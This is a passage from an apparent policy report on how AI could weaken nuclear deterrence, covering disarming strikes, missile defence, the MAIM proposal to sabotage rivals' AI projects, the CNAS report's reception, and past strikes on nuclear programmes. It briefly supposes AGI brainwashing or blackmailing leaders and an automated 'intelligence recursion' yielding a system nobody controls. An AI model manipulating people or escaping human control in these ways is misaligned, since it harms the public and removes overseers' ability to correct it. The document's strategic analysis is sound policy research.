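Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that more sensors would solve the problem. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and an analyst needs some independent basis for deciding what to ignore. Second, a computer has to reconcile each new piece of data with all the rest. The computing power required can grow much faster than the amount of data, so the answer may come too late to be useful.

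Lin notes that the second argument applies to the worst cases, and commanders may face only average ones. Approximate answers also require far less computing. But they are less useful in a disarming strike than in most battles, because even if the attacker finds 19 of an enemy's 20 launchers, the remaining one could destroy a city.

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the whole operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If an attacker had to destroy 100 launchers and submarines, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. The outcomes may not be independent, because one AI system might guide the whole attack. That could raise the chance of complete success, but a decoy that fooled the system once might fool it every time.

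An attacker could still test parts of the plan. For example, it could spend years practising tracking its rival's submarines in peacetime and checking its guesses about their positions against later sightings. This might give it confidence that it could find the submarines, though not that it could destroy everything at once.

Fearon also points out that no computer can predict a coin toss without information it cannot get. An attacker therefore could not predict the course of a submarine whose captain chose each turn by tossing a coin. This helps only if the attacker loses track of the submarine, because an attacker whose sensors could follow it continuously would not need to predict its next turn.

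AI can also help the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz 2025), another review of Geist's book, describes "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI-generated fakes and false signals to mislead an enemy. Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces best and can test decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. This advantage shrinks if the attacker's AI is much better, because the defender cannot be sure that a decoy that fools its own systems will also fool the attacker's.

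### Disabling command systems

Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest that a cyberattack on command systems may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and safe from almost any attack, but the networks connecting leaders to their forces are more exposed.

Fearon mainly proposes isolating these systems more thoroughly from other networks and using random codes printed on paper for messages that must travel by radio. If the sender uses each code only once and keeps it secret, even a superintelligent computer cannot decipher the message, because the encrypted text contains no pattern to find. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not networked and rely on fairly simple technology.

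Keeping a system off the internet does not guarantee its safety, since Stuxnet reached the enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected. But Stuxnet had months to do its damage, while an attack on nuclear command would have to work at a chosen moment. If the victim discovered the intrusion beforehand, it might put its forces on alert and disperse them, leaving the attacker worse off than before.

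Fearon notes that disabling the command system would also work only temporarily. The attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons before the victim restored communications. The same is true of killing the president, who has sole authority to launch American nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib suggest that Washington could give launch authority to more people if it feared assassination by drones.

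Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's five biggest problems in that case.

### Defending against missiles

The United States has 44 interceptors to shoot down long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Space-based interceptors could attack missiles soon after launch, but most would be over other parts of the world at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. The Trump administration expects its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, to take three years to build, which the essay describes as optimistic. A rival could use that time to build more missiles.

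Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would survive. A defence that stopped 90% of those would let three through on average, and each could destroy much of a city. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 30, the defence would need a success rate above 99.6% against each warhead.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons that arrive by other means. Fearon mentions smuggling, small nuclear devices hidden in advance and underwater drones, and the forum essay adds stealth bombers. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. Some of these alternatives would create new dangers. A bomb hidden in a rival's harbour, for instance, would deter only a rival that knew about it, and that rival might treat it as an act of war.

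### How quickly countermeasures could work

Most of these replies depend on the threatened country having time to adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast other states can protect their arsenals. If the advantage comes faster, those states are vulnerable for a time, even if they would be safe again a few years later.

Some threats to a country's retaliatory forces would give it plenty of warning. It would notice a rival building thousands of new satellites or interceptors, and could start on countermeasures before they were ready. But if the rival got better at analysing data it already collects, the country would see almost no sign of it. It might not learn that its launchers had become easy to find, and so might see no reason to build decoys.

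Pimpale thinks that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but that an attacker with better AI would find ways around them even faster. Fearon stresses that the attacker faces delays too, because it has to turn ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. According to the forum essay, the result would depend on the country under threat. China could use its own AI industry to improve its forces and would probably keep them able to survive any disarming strike. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry, so it would gain less from the extra time. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable.

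A reliable disarming strike by the United States or China against the other looks unlikely as long as both have advanced AI and keep adapting. The most plausible exception is a sudden, hidden improvement in one side's ability to find the other's launchers, and even then the other's submarines would probably survive.

However, Fearon concedes that improvements from AI too small to make a disarming strike possible could still set off an arms race. Suppose that a country has 600 warheads and its rival's ability to destroy them rises from 80% to 95%. The number expected to survive falls from 120 to 30. Thirty warheads could still do enormous damage, but if the country's planners insisted on 120 surviving, they would need an arsenal of 2,400. The rival would then face four times as many warheads and might fear a first strike itself. Poseidon shows how strongly a state can react to a limited threat,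 since 44 interceptors could never have stopped Russia's whole arsenal.

### When a false fear is enough

As Mueller stresses, deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's AI programme even if Fearon is right.

The two sides may react differently to the same estimate. If a disarming strike had a 60% chance of success, the attacker would probably hold back because of the 40% chance of losing its own cities, but the potential victim would still face a 60% chance of being left defenceless. A capability could therefore frighten the other side even if it were too unreliable for its owner to use. Fearon points out that nobody can test such a strike, but this offers the victim little comfort, because the victim cannot confirm that it would fail.

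The table uses invented figures to show how the security of each side's nuclear forces affects a country that is behind in AI (the laggard) and considering an attack on the leader's programme. The attack has a 50% chance of success, a 20% chance of provoking retaliation and a direct cost of 1 unit. If the laggard's own nuclear forces look secure, success averts a loss of 100 units, mostly in foreign influence. If they look fragile, it averts a loss of 400. Retaliation does 1,200 units of harm if the leader's forces are secure, but only 300 if the laggard could destroy most of them first.

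| Laggard's forces | Leader's forces | Expected gain | Expected cost | Is the attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Secure | 50 | 241 | No |
| Fragile | Secure | 200 | 241 | No |
| Secure | Fragile | 50 | 61 | No |
| Fragile | Fragile | 200 | 61 | Yes |

Secure forces give the laggard less reason to attack and allow the leader to punish an attack. In this example, it is enough for either side's forces to be secure. A large AI lead would probably make only the laggard's forces fragile, but that leaves little margin for error, because the laggard would still attack if it put its potential loss at 500 instead of 400. Both sides' forces are more likely to look fragile if both countries have powerful AI and neither has adapted its arsenal. Each might then fear a disarming strike in a crisis, which Fearon considers more likely to lead to war than a strike planned in peacetime.

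The laggard also has a reason to attack soon, because the leader has to be careful about how it retaliates while the laggard can still destroy its cities. Once the leader had disarmed the laggard or built a good missile shield, it could retaliate much more freely. If the chance of retaliation rose from 20% to 60%, the expected loss from attacking a leader with secure forces would rise from 241 to 721. A later attack would probably also achieve less, because the leader would already have trained the AI that mattered.

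*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a gap of several months in AI capabilities could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. But Pimpale estimates that even a country with a large lead would need years to turn it into the ability to carry out a disarming strike. A government that attacked because of a gap of a few months would be acting on a forecast, when it might still have time to protect its forces.

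The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a false fear of this kind. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was producing missiles "like sausages". American leaders feared that a missile attack could destroy their bombers on the ground, though the United States was soon well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States responded by keeping some bombers in the air at all times, building warning radars and speeding up its own missile programme, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. The case suggests that a frightened state will repair its deterrent if it can. A state that expected AGI to defeat every repair might attack instead.

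### Keeping second-strike forces credible

Governments can make a disarming strike less plausible by isolating command systems, building decoys, adding backup communications and keeping more submarines at sea. Most of these measures do not make it easier to attack anyone.

Other remedies are quicker but more dangerous. A frightened government might plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, give more officers the authority to launch them, or build a "dead hand" system that would retaliate automatically. Suppose a country faces a 0.1% chance each year of a disarming strike. A faster launch procedure that removed this danger but added a 0.5% annual chance of accidental war would make nuclear war more likely overall. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. An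 automatic system might have had no one to make that judgement.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in such risky ways. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. If so, one state's lead in AI could frighten its rivals into automating their launch systems, and so increase the danger of accidental nuclear war for the leading state as well.

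The major nuclear powers could agree on some limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that this principle is necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed what it means in practice and leaders under stress may simply trust an AI system's advice. It recommends a binding agreement if possible, technical barriers to stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, and less reliance on rapid retaliation.

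Limits on interceptors or surveillance satellites would address the fear of being disarmed more directly. The FAI commentary says the leading country would probably reject them because only the laggard would benefit. But the leader would benefit too, because the laggard would have less reason to attack the leader's AI programme. In the example above, making the laggard's forces secure again would reduce its expected gain from attacking from 200 to 50. Whether this would be worth giving up a military advantage depends on how likely the leader thinks an attack is.

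*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that could help a state prove that its AI development did not threaten others' nuclear deterrents. Such a claim would be difficult to verify because the same AI methods could be used to study the ocean or to hunt submarines. Slowing AI development would be simpler to understand and would give countermeasures more time to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists nuclear instability among its reasons for not racing.

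Governments and companies could also be more careful about what they promise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. A description that appeals to investors may lead a foreign general to expect that the United States will soon have millions of new weapons designers. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped to provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. If American claims meant to promote an AGI programme convinced Chinese leaders that their deterrent was about to fail, they could attack the programme.

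Playing down AGI also has drawbacks. A government that wants money to protect its submarines has to tell legislators why the submarines may be at risk, and its rivals will hear the explanation. Reassurance also has to match the government's actions, which Mueller expects foreign audiences to give more weight than its words. If Washington told Beijing that AGI would not threaten China's deterrent while building Golden Dome and satellites that could track mobile launchers, Chinese leaders would have good reason not to believe it.

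## Using the threat of strikes to stop a rival's AI programme

A rival might be less afraid if it knew it could stop any AI project that threatened it. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Each country would keep the ability to sabotage, or "maim", the other's most dangerous AI projects, and the fear of sabotage would discourage both from racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a forecast of how great powers will behave and as a policy they should adopt, and a critic can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

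### The case for MAIM

The argument is that a country that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way round its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would rather risk war than let it reach that position. The leading country would foresee this and slow down, because a negotiated limit on AI would be better than a war with a nuclear power.

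In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja single out an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people, as the activity to deter. It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to object.

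Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- espionage, to find out how far the rival has got
- covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run or using an insider to tamper with a model
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it
- physical attacks on data centres
- threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI, or a wider conflict.

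Hendrycks and Khoja think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They add that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Several measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither side mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill few people. They would agree which AI projects were threatening, let each other check for these, and leave ordinary AI services alone. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival saw this as an escalation. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and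 Khoja want the arrangement to last some years, until governments can move to limits that each side can verify.

### How retaliation weakens the threat

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before anyone can use it, whereas under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country can own thousands of nuclear weapons and face punishment only if it uses them. A country that expects sabotage to ruin its project has less reason to start it, so MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. But if the threat fails to deter, the state that made it has to either attack a country that has attacked nobody or back down.

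The threatened country may be able to retaliate. Suppose China is deciding whether to sabotage an American project. The sabotage has a 50% chance of averting a loss of 100 units, but China would lose 1 unit by carrying it out and another 100 if the United States retaliated. By the inequality used throughout this report, China would carry out its threat if it put the chance of retaliation below 49%. If the United States convinced China that the chance was 60%, the threat would become a bluff, and an American laboratory could ignore it.

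The better a state is at deterring attacks on its own AI programme, the less MAIM restrains it. The United States and China would each like to threaten the other's projects while using the threat of retaliation to protect its own. If both deter attacks, the race continues, but if only one does, MAIM restrains the other. If it were behind, China would have to rely mostly on cyberattacks and covert sabotage to threaten US projects, whereas the United States in the same position could also threaten to bomb Chinese data centres.

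In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call the risk of retaliation the biggest problem with the credibility of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, because American policy leaves open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because a state would sabotage a threatening project without waiting for an attack. This answers the complaint that a state might be unable to strike back after an AI attack, but not the complaint that fear of the target's retaliation would stop the sabotage. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact red line, noting that American generals have suggested answering very destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with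 nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems eager to find out where the line is. But if that threat is as effective as they think, it could also protect an American superintelligence project from Chinese cyberattacks.

A state could limit itself to covert sabotage, which is less likely to provoke retaliation but would probably delay a large programme only briefly. Escalating gradually would give the target time to improve its security and make its own threats.

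### Objections to MAIM and its defenders' replies

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND's critical reply of March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the country seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance of power. Their argument is weak under present law, because training a model is not an armed attack. They are really predicting that governments will come to tolerate sabotage once they understand what superintelligence could do, and they observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney agree that attitudes would have to change a great deal, because governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous.

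Rehman and his colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without an agreed framework, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A framework might well reduce premature attacks if both governments used it. However, MAIM also encourages them to prepare attacks and to see sabotage as legitimate, so a state that misread its rival's progress would be more willing to act on its mistake.

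Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that they think made MAD work. They find four clearly missing: an unmistakable trigger for a response, a threat that both sides can see coming, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the ability to respond would survive an attack, whether the response would succeed, and whether each side would keep control of its own systems. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM works differently, and add that MAD has lasted despite falling short of its supposed requirements. They have a point about attribution, since the risk of sabotage may discourage a laboratory even if it never learns who was responsible. The missing trigger is a more serious problem, because laboratories automate their research step by step, and it may be impossible to identify when people stopped mattering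 to it.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if necessary. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, also doubts that governments will have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuading to spy on a rival's AI industry and prepare ways to disrupt it. They are probably right, but a president who authorises those preparations may still refuse to order the disruption.

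*Against racing to AGI* doubts MAIM's premise that winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely. If it would not, the losers would have less reason to risk war. The paper prefers international cooperation but allows that carefully designed deterrence might help. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not address the paper.

### Delaney's three premises

In the IAPS essay, Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and estimates the chance that each is true, assuming the earlier ones are.

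| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM works as a forecast. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down, which would be the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

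Delaney notes that the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. If a public American promise to retaliate lowered the second and third estimates to 40% each, the chance that MAIM works would fall to 11%. But the chance of a damaging attack without an American retreat would still be 17%, because although China would be less likely to attack, the United States would also be less likely to retreat after an attack. In this example, the promise protects American AI but does not make the most dangerous outcome less likely.

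The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney gives reasons to doubt each. Many influential people in China do not expect today's kind of AI to lead to superintelligence. China also has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington may think it is bluffing even when it is not. On the other side, Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Wildeford and Delaney point out that politics could discourage or encourage a deal with China, because opponents could call it a surrender to blackmail, while anti-war feeling could lead Washington to settle when it should not.

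Whether governments should want MAIM to work is a separate question. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown by both the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. People have more reason to accept the risk of strikes in return for extra time if they think AI will be very hard to control, and less reason if they think a nuclear war would do lasting damage to civilisation.

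### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

The MAIM proposal deals mainly with threats that would hold back the leading country. The CNAS report of August 2026, by Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States should do if China pulled ahead. Of its nine recommendations, the one on intervention calls for "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". The others include opening diplomatic channels with China and tracking progress towards AGI. The report's summary does not mention bombing. It also rejects the simple form of MAIM's first premise, holding that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance.

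Newspapers and websites concentrated on the military option. Wilkins put the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" under a headline that said it was time to consider strikes. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes a list of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures that includes preventive strikes on data centres. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Several headlines blurred the difference between studying strikes in those terms and recommending them.

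Some coverage also changed the meaning of what Stokes said. At an online event in early September, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify such measures. He compared this task to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video report from Shanghai, presented him as likening preventive strikes to Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons.

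Chinese commentators reacted angrily. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, told 看看新闻 in effect that Americans talk this way because they are rattled. 观察者网 wrote that competition in technology is no reason for war. It conceded that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing such strikes openly would poison relations. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who considered it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might later use them.

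Hu Xijin, who called for retaliation on American soil in response to the report, took it more seriously than most because Stokes had worked on national security in the Obama administration. He also named American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific as targets, and urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal as its final "trump card", according to 蕃新聞. None of these reactions was an official statement of policy.

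Still, the exchange shows how easily a threat to stop an AI programme produces a counter-threat. Stokes had not offered Beijing a choice, for instance by promising that data centres would be safe if China avoided a particular activity. Chinese readers learned that an influential American was thinking about strikes, but not how China could prevent them. At the time, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, which would have been a better place than the press to discuss such conditions.

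### Why the target must believe that stopping will spare it

A robber's threat to shoot works only if the victim expects to live after handing over the money. Strategists call this the assurance problem. More forceful threats against a rival may make the problem worse, because a state that seems determined to attack anyway gives its target no reason to give in.

A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if the target keeps racing, *b* the chance if it stops, *L* the harm an attack would do, and *G* what the target gives up by stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

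(*a* − *b*)*L* > *G*

Suppose that *L* is 100, *G* is 40 and *a* is 60%. If the target is sure that stopping will spare it, *b* is zero and the target should stop, because 60 is more than 40. If it thinks there is a 25% chance of being attacked even after stopping, the left-hand side falls to 35, which is less than 40, and it should keep racing. Lowering *b* helps exactly as much as raising *a* by the same amount, and provokes the target less.

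Rehman and his colleagues argue that halting a programme would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its programme either way. In that case *L* equals *G*, and because *a* − *b* cannot be more than 1, the left-hand side of the inequality can never exceed the right. The target might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threatening state can demand less. If it objects only to fully automated AI research, the target can keep the rest of its programme and *G* is much smaller. They add that a state that races anyway must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to rivals. Demanding less is a good answer to the objection, but it works only if an attack would do clearly more harm than losing the forbidden research. Sabotage confined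 to that research would again make *L* and *G* equal. The attacker therefore has to threaten wider damage, for example to the data centres that run ordinary services, and this is more likely to bring retaliation.

MAIM also makes it hard for a state to assure its rival that it won't attack if the rival complies. To be able to sabotage the rival's project, the state has to find routes into its networks and keep them ready. If the rival stops the project and then discovers those routes, it may conclude that an attack is coming anyway. It may conclude the same if a training run fails by accident and its engineers suspect foreign sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja count it as a strength that sabotage can deter without attribution. But a target that does not know who is sabotaging it does not know whose demands to meet, and a third country could keep attacking after the first two had reached a deal.

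Whether the threatening state limits its own AI programme matters just as much. If China demanded that American laboratories stop while its own continued, the United States would give up its lead as well as its project. Delaney thinks such a demand would probably lead the United States to escalate, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own programme. Suppose those limits lowered *G* from 40 to 15. The target would then stop even with a 25% chance of being attacked after stopping, because 35 is more than 15.

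The leading country could also promise not to use superintelligence to destroy its rival. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its models' instructions that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a model without that rule. China would need some way to check this, and Washington might not want to bind itself so tightly. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would make victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which would allow victory with almost no losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rival alone because it could still lose trade, resources and perhaps some cities in a confrontation, which gives the weaker side some reassurance but no guarantee.

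### Resilience, restraint and reassurance

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that reverses most of MAIM's advice. The United States would protect its AI programme against attack, make its progress hard to follow, and commit itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination between the two sides. It would leave open an American victory in the race, which is also why it would alarm China most.

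RAND's "Rideout" strategy also emphasises protection, but it does not aim to win. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller base their approach to AI on the developments that made the Cold War rivalry more stable. They want to make the American AI sector more resilient so that it deters conflict without disrupting technological progress. A country whose AI can recover from sabotage loses less by waiting for good evidence of who was responsible, and has less need to threaten war over a single data centre.

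Rideout avoids the assurance problem because a government using it demands nothing from its rival. For the same reason, it does not stop the rival from building a dangerous system. It suits a government that expects an AI lead to be temporary or of limited use, but is little help to one that believes the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage.

Resilience can also make a very frightened rival more dangerous. Suppose the rival can choose between covert sabotage, with a 50% chance of success and a total expected loss of 6 units, and an open strike, with a 60% chance of success and an expected loss of 70. Better security then cuts sabotage's chance of success to 5% but does not protect against missiles.

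| Loss the rival would avert (*V*) | Its best choice before | Its best choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | No attack | No attack |
| 12 to 117 | Sabotage | No attack |
| 117 to 640 | Sabotage | Open strike |
| Above 640 | Open strike | Open strike |

Better security prevents attacks by a moderately worried rival but leads a very worried one to use missiles instead of sabotage. Delaney makes a similar argument for leaving some weaknesses in place, since a rival that can watch a project and disrupt it by cyberattack is less likely to bomb it. However, these weaknesses may also lead moderately worried rivals to keep sabotaging each other when they would otherwise do nothing.

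The next table, which draws partly on Delaney's recommendations, shows where the two approaches conflict.

| Measure | If MAIM is the goal | If resilience is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres far from cities | Useful, because an attack would kill fewer people | Doubtful, because the attacker has less to fear |
| Security that can keep out the most capable states | Harmful, because rivals can no longer watch or sabotage the project | Useful |
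| Underground sites or training spread over many places | Harmful | Useful |
| A promise of severe retaliation | Harmful, because sabotage becomes harder to threaten | Useful if rivals believe it |
| Better ways to verify limits on AI | Useful | Useful, if inspectors do not learn how to defeat the backups |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states, but leaving a laboratory's security weak for a rival's benefit could help those groups steal it. The laboratory would need defences that could stop them but not China, and a thief could buy or copy the methods that Chinese spies use. Building a data centre on open ground is safer in this respect, because it exposes the site to missiles without making theft easier.

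Mutual restraint would make both sabotage and protection less urgent. A RAND model of the choice to accelerate AGI development suggests that countries will keep speeding up until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires each government to see the danger, to know that the other sees it, and to know that the other knows they both see it. Two leaders who privately feared losing control of AI might still race because each thought the other was unconcerned. Official talks can help even without an agreement, as long as both sides openly admit their fears.

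*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines restraint and assurance with resilience, which makes sense given the example above. Reassurance lowers *V*. If it lowered a frightened rival's estimate from 300 to 100, better security would prevent an attack rather than make it worse. A government that strengthened its defences before offering reassurance would go through a dangerous period in which its defences were stronger but its rival was still frightened.

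Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual vulnerability would lead to cooperation, because governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. A rival that could still disrupt a project could also enforce an agreement if the other side cheated. This is the best argument for leaving some AI facilities unprotected. A government might protect backups of its existing models and the computers that run banks and hospitals, while leaving its largest training sites exposed. The rival could then interrupt training of the next system without crippling the economy that depends on the present ones. But the same chips can both train models and run them, so the rival would need to check that the protected computers were not secretly finishing the training run.

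## Evidence from strikes on nuclear programmes and from crisis exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival because it feared the rival's AGI. But governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear programmes, when they could either attack while a rival was still developing a weapon or wait until the rival could use it. The table lists seven such decisions.

| Possible attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Decision | Military retaliation in the following year |
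|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | No strike | |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | No strike | |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Strike | None |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Possibly one or two | No strike | |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Strike | None |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | No | Strike | Missiles at Israel and at an American base |
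| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | No | Strike | Missiles and drones across the region |

### Programmes that rivals left alone

In 1963 American intelligence expected China to test a nuclear bomb within a year or two. That July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes and discussed landing commandos from Taiwan, which would have made the American role easier to deny.

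The State Department's planners argued against a strike. China might respond by attacking Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and the United States would look like an aggressor. A strike would also only delay the programme, and perhaps not by much, because nobody could be sure the Americans had found all the important plants. The planners also thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little, since China would not dare to use it against a country with thousands of warheads. In terms of the inequality, *V* was modest, *p* was doubtful, and the expected harm from retaliation outweighed the expected gain.

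In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They added that if the two countries went to war for some other reason, they would look closely at attacking China's nuclear plants. Governments at war over Taiwan may reason the same way about attacking each other's data centres.

China tested its bomb that October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not yet ready. A strike aimed at stopping plutonium production would have missed the uranium used in the bomb.

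Five years later the Soviet Union considered an attack of its own. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August, over lunch in Washington, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. China had nuclear weapons but few means of delivering them. The Soviet Union had far more of both and could probably have destroyed most of China's.

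A conventional war may have worried Soviet leaders more than China's few bombs. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to remove the Chinese threat once and for all, while others feared an endless fight against a country with an enormous population. Soviet leaders also learned that the United States would object to an attack. The Soviet Union and China began border talks in October, after Chinese leaders had left Beijing and put their forces on alert for a surprise attack.

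The 1969 crisis is the only one of the seven in which the target definitely had nuclear weapons, so it resembles the Chinese-American case most closely. It suggests that even a small and vulnerable arsenal may help to deter a much stronger state. But the Soviet leaders might have been bluffing to bring China to the negotiating table, in which case there was no planned attack for China's arsenal to deter.

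The danger was clearer in Korea. In May 1994 North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had asked for a plan to destroy the site from the air. He and his staff were confident that the plan would work without spreading radioactive material over the region.

Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, excluding civilians. Perry favoured sanctions and sending more troops to South Korea, and did not recommend the strike. Sending troops was also risky, because North Korea might attack before they arrived. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and found the basis for a deal. The deal froze the reactor for eight years,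 and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

This is the best historical evidence that conventional retaliation alone can prevent an attack on a feared programme. Perry thought *p* was high, so doubt about whether the bombs would work played little part. North Korea threatened something the United States valued, the capital of an ally, and could carry out the threat within minutes. China can similarly threaten Taiwan and American bases in Japan, though both are better defended against its missiles than Seoul was against artillery.

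### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. He wanted to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

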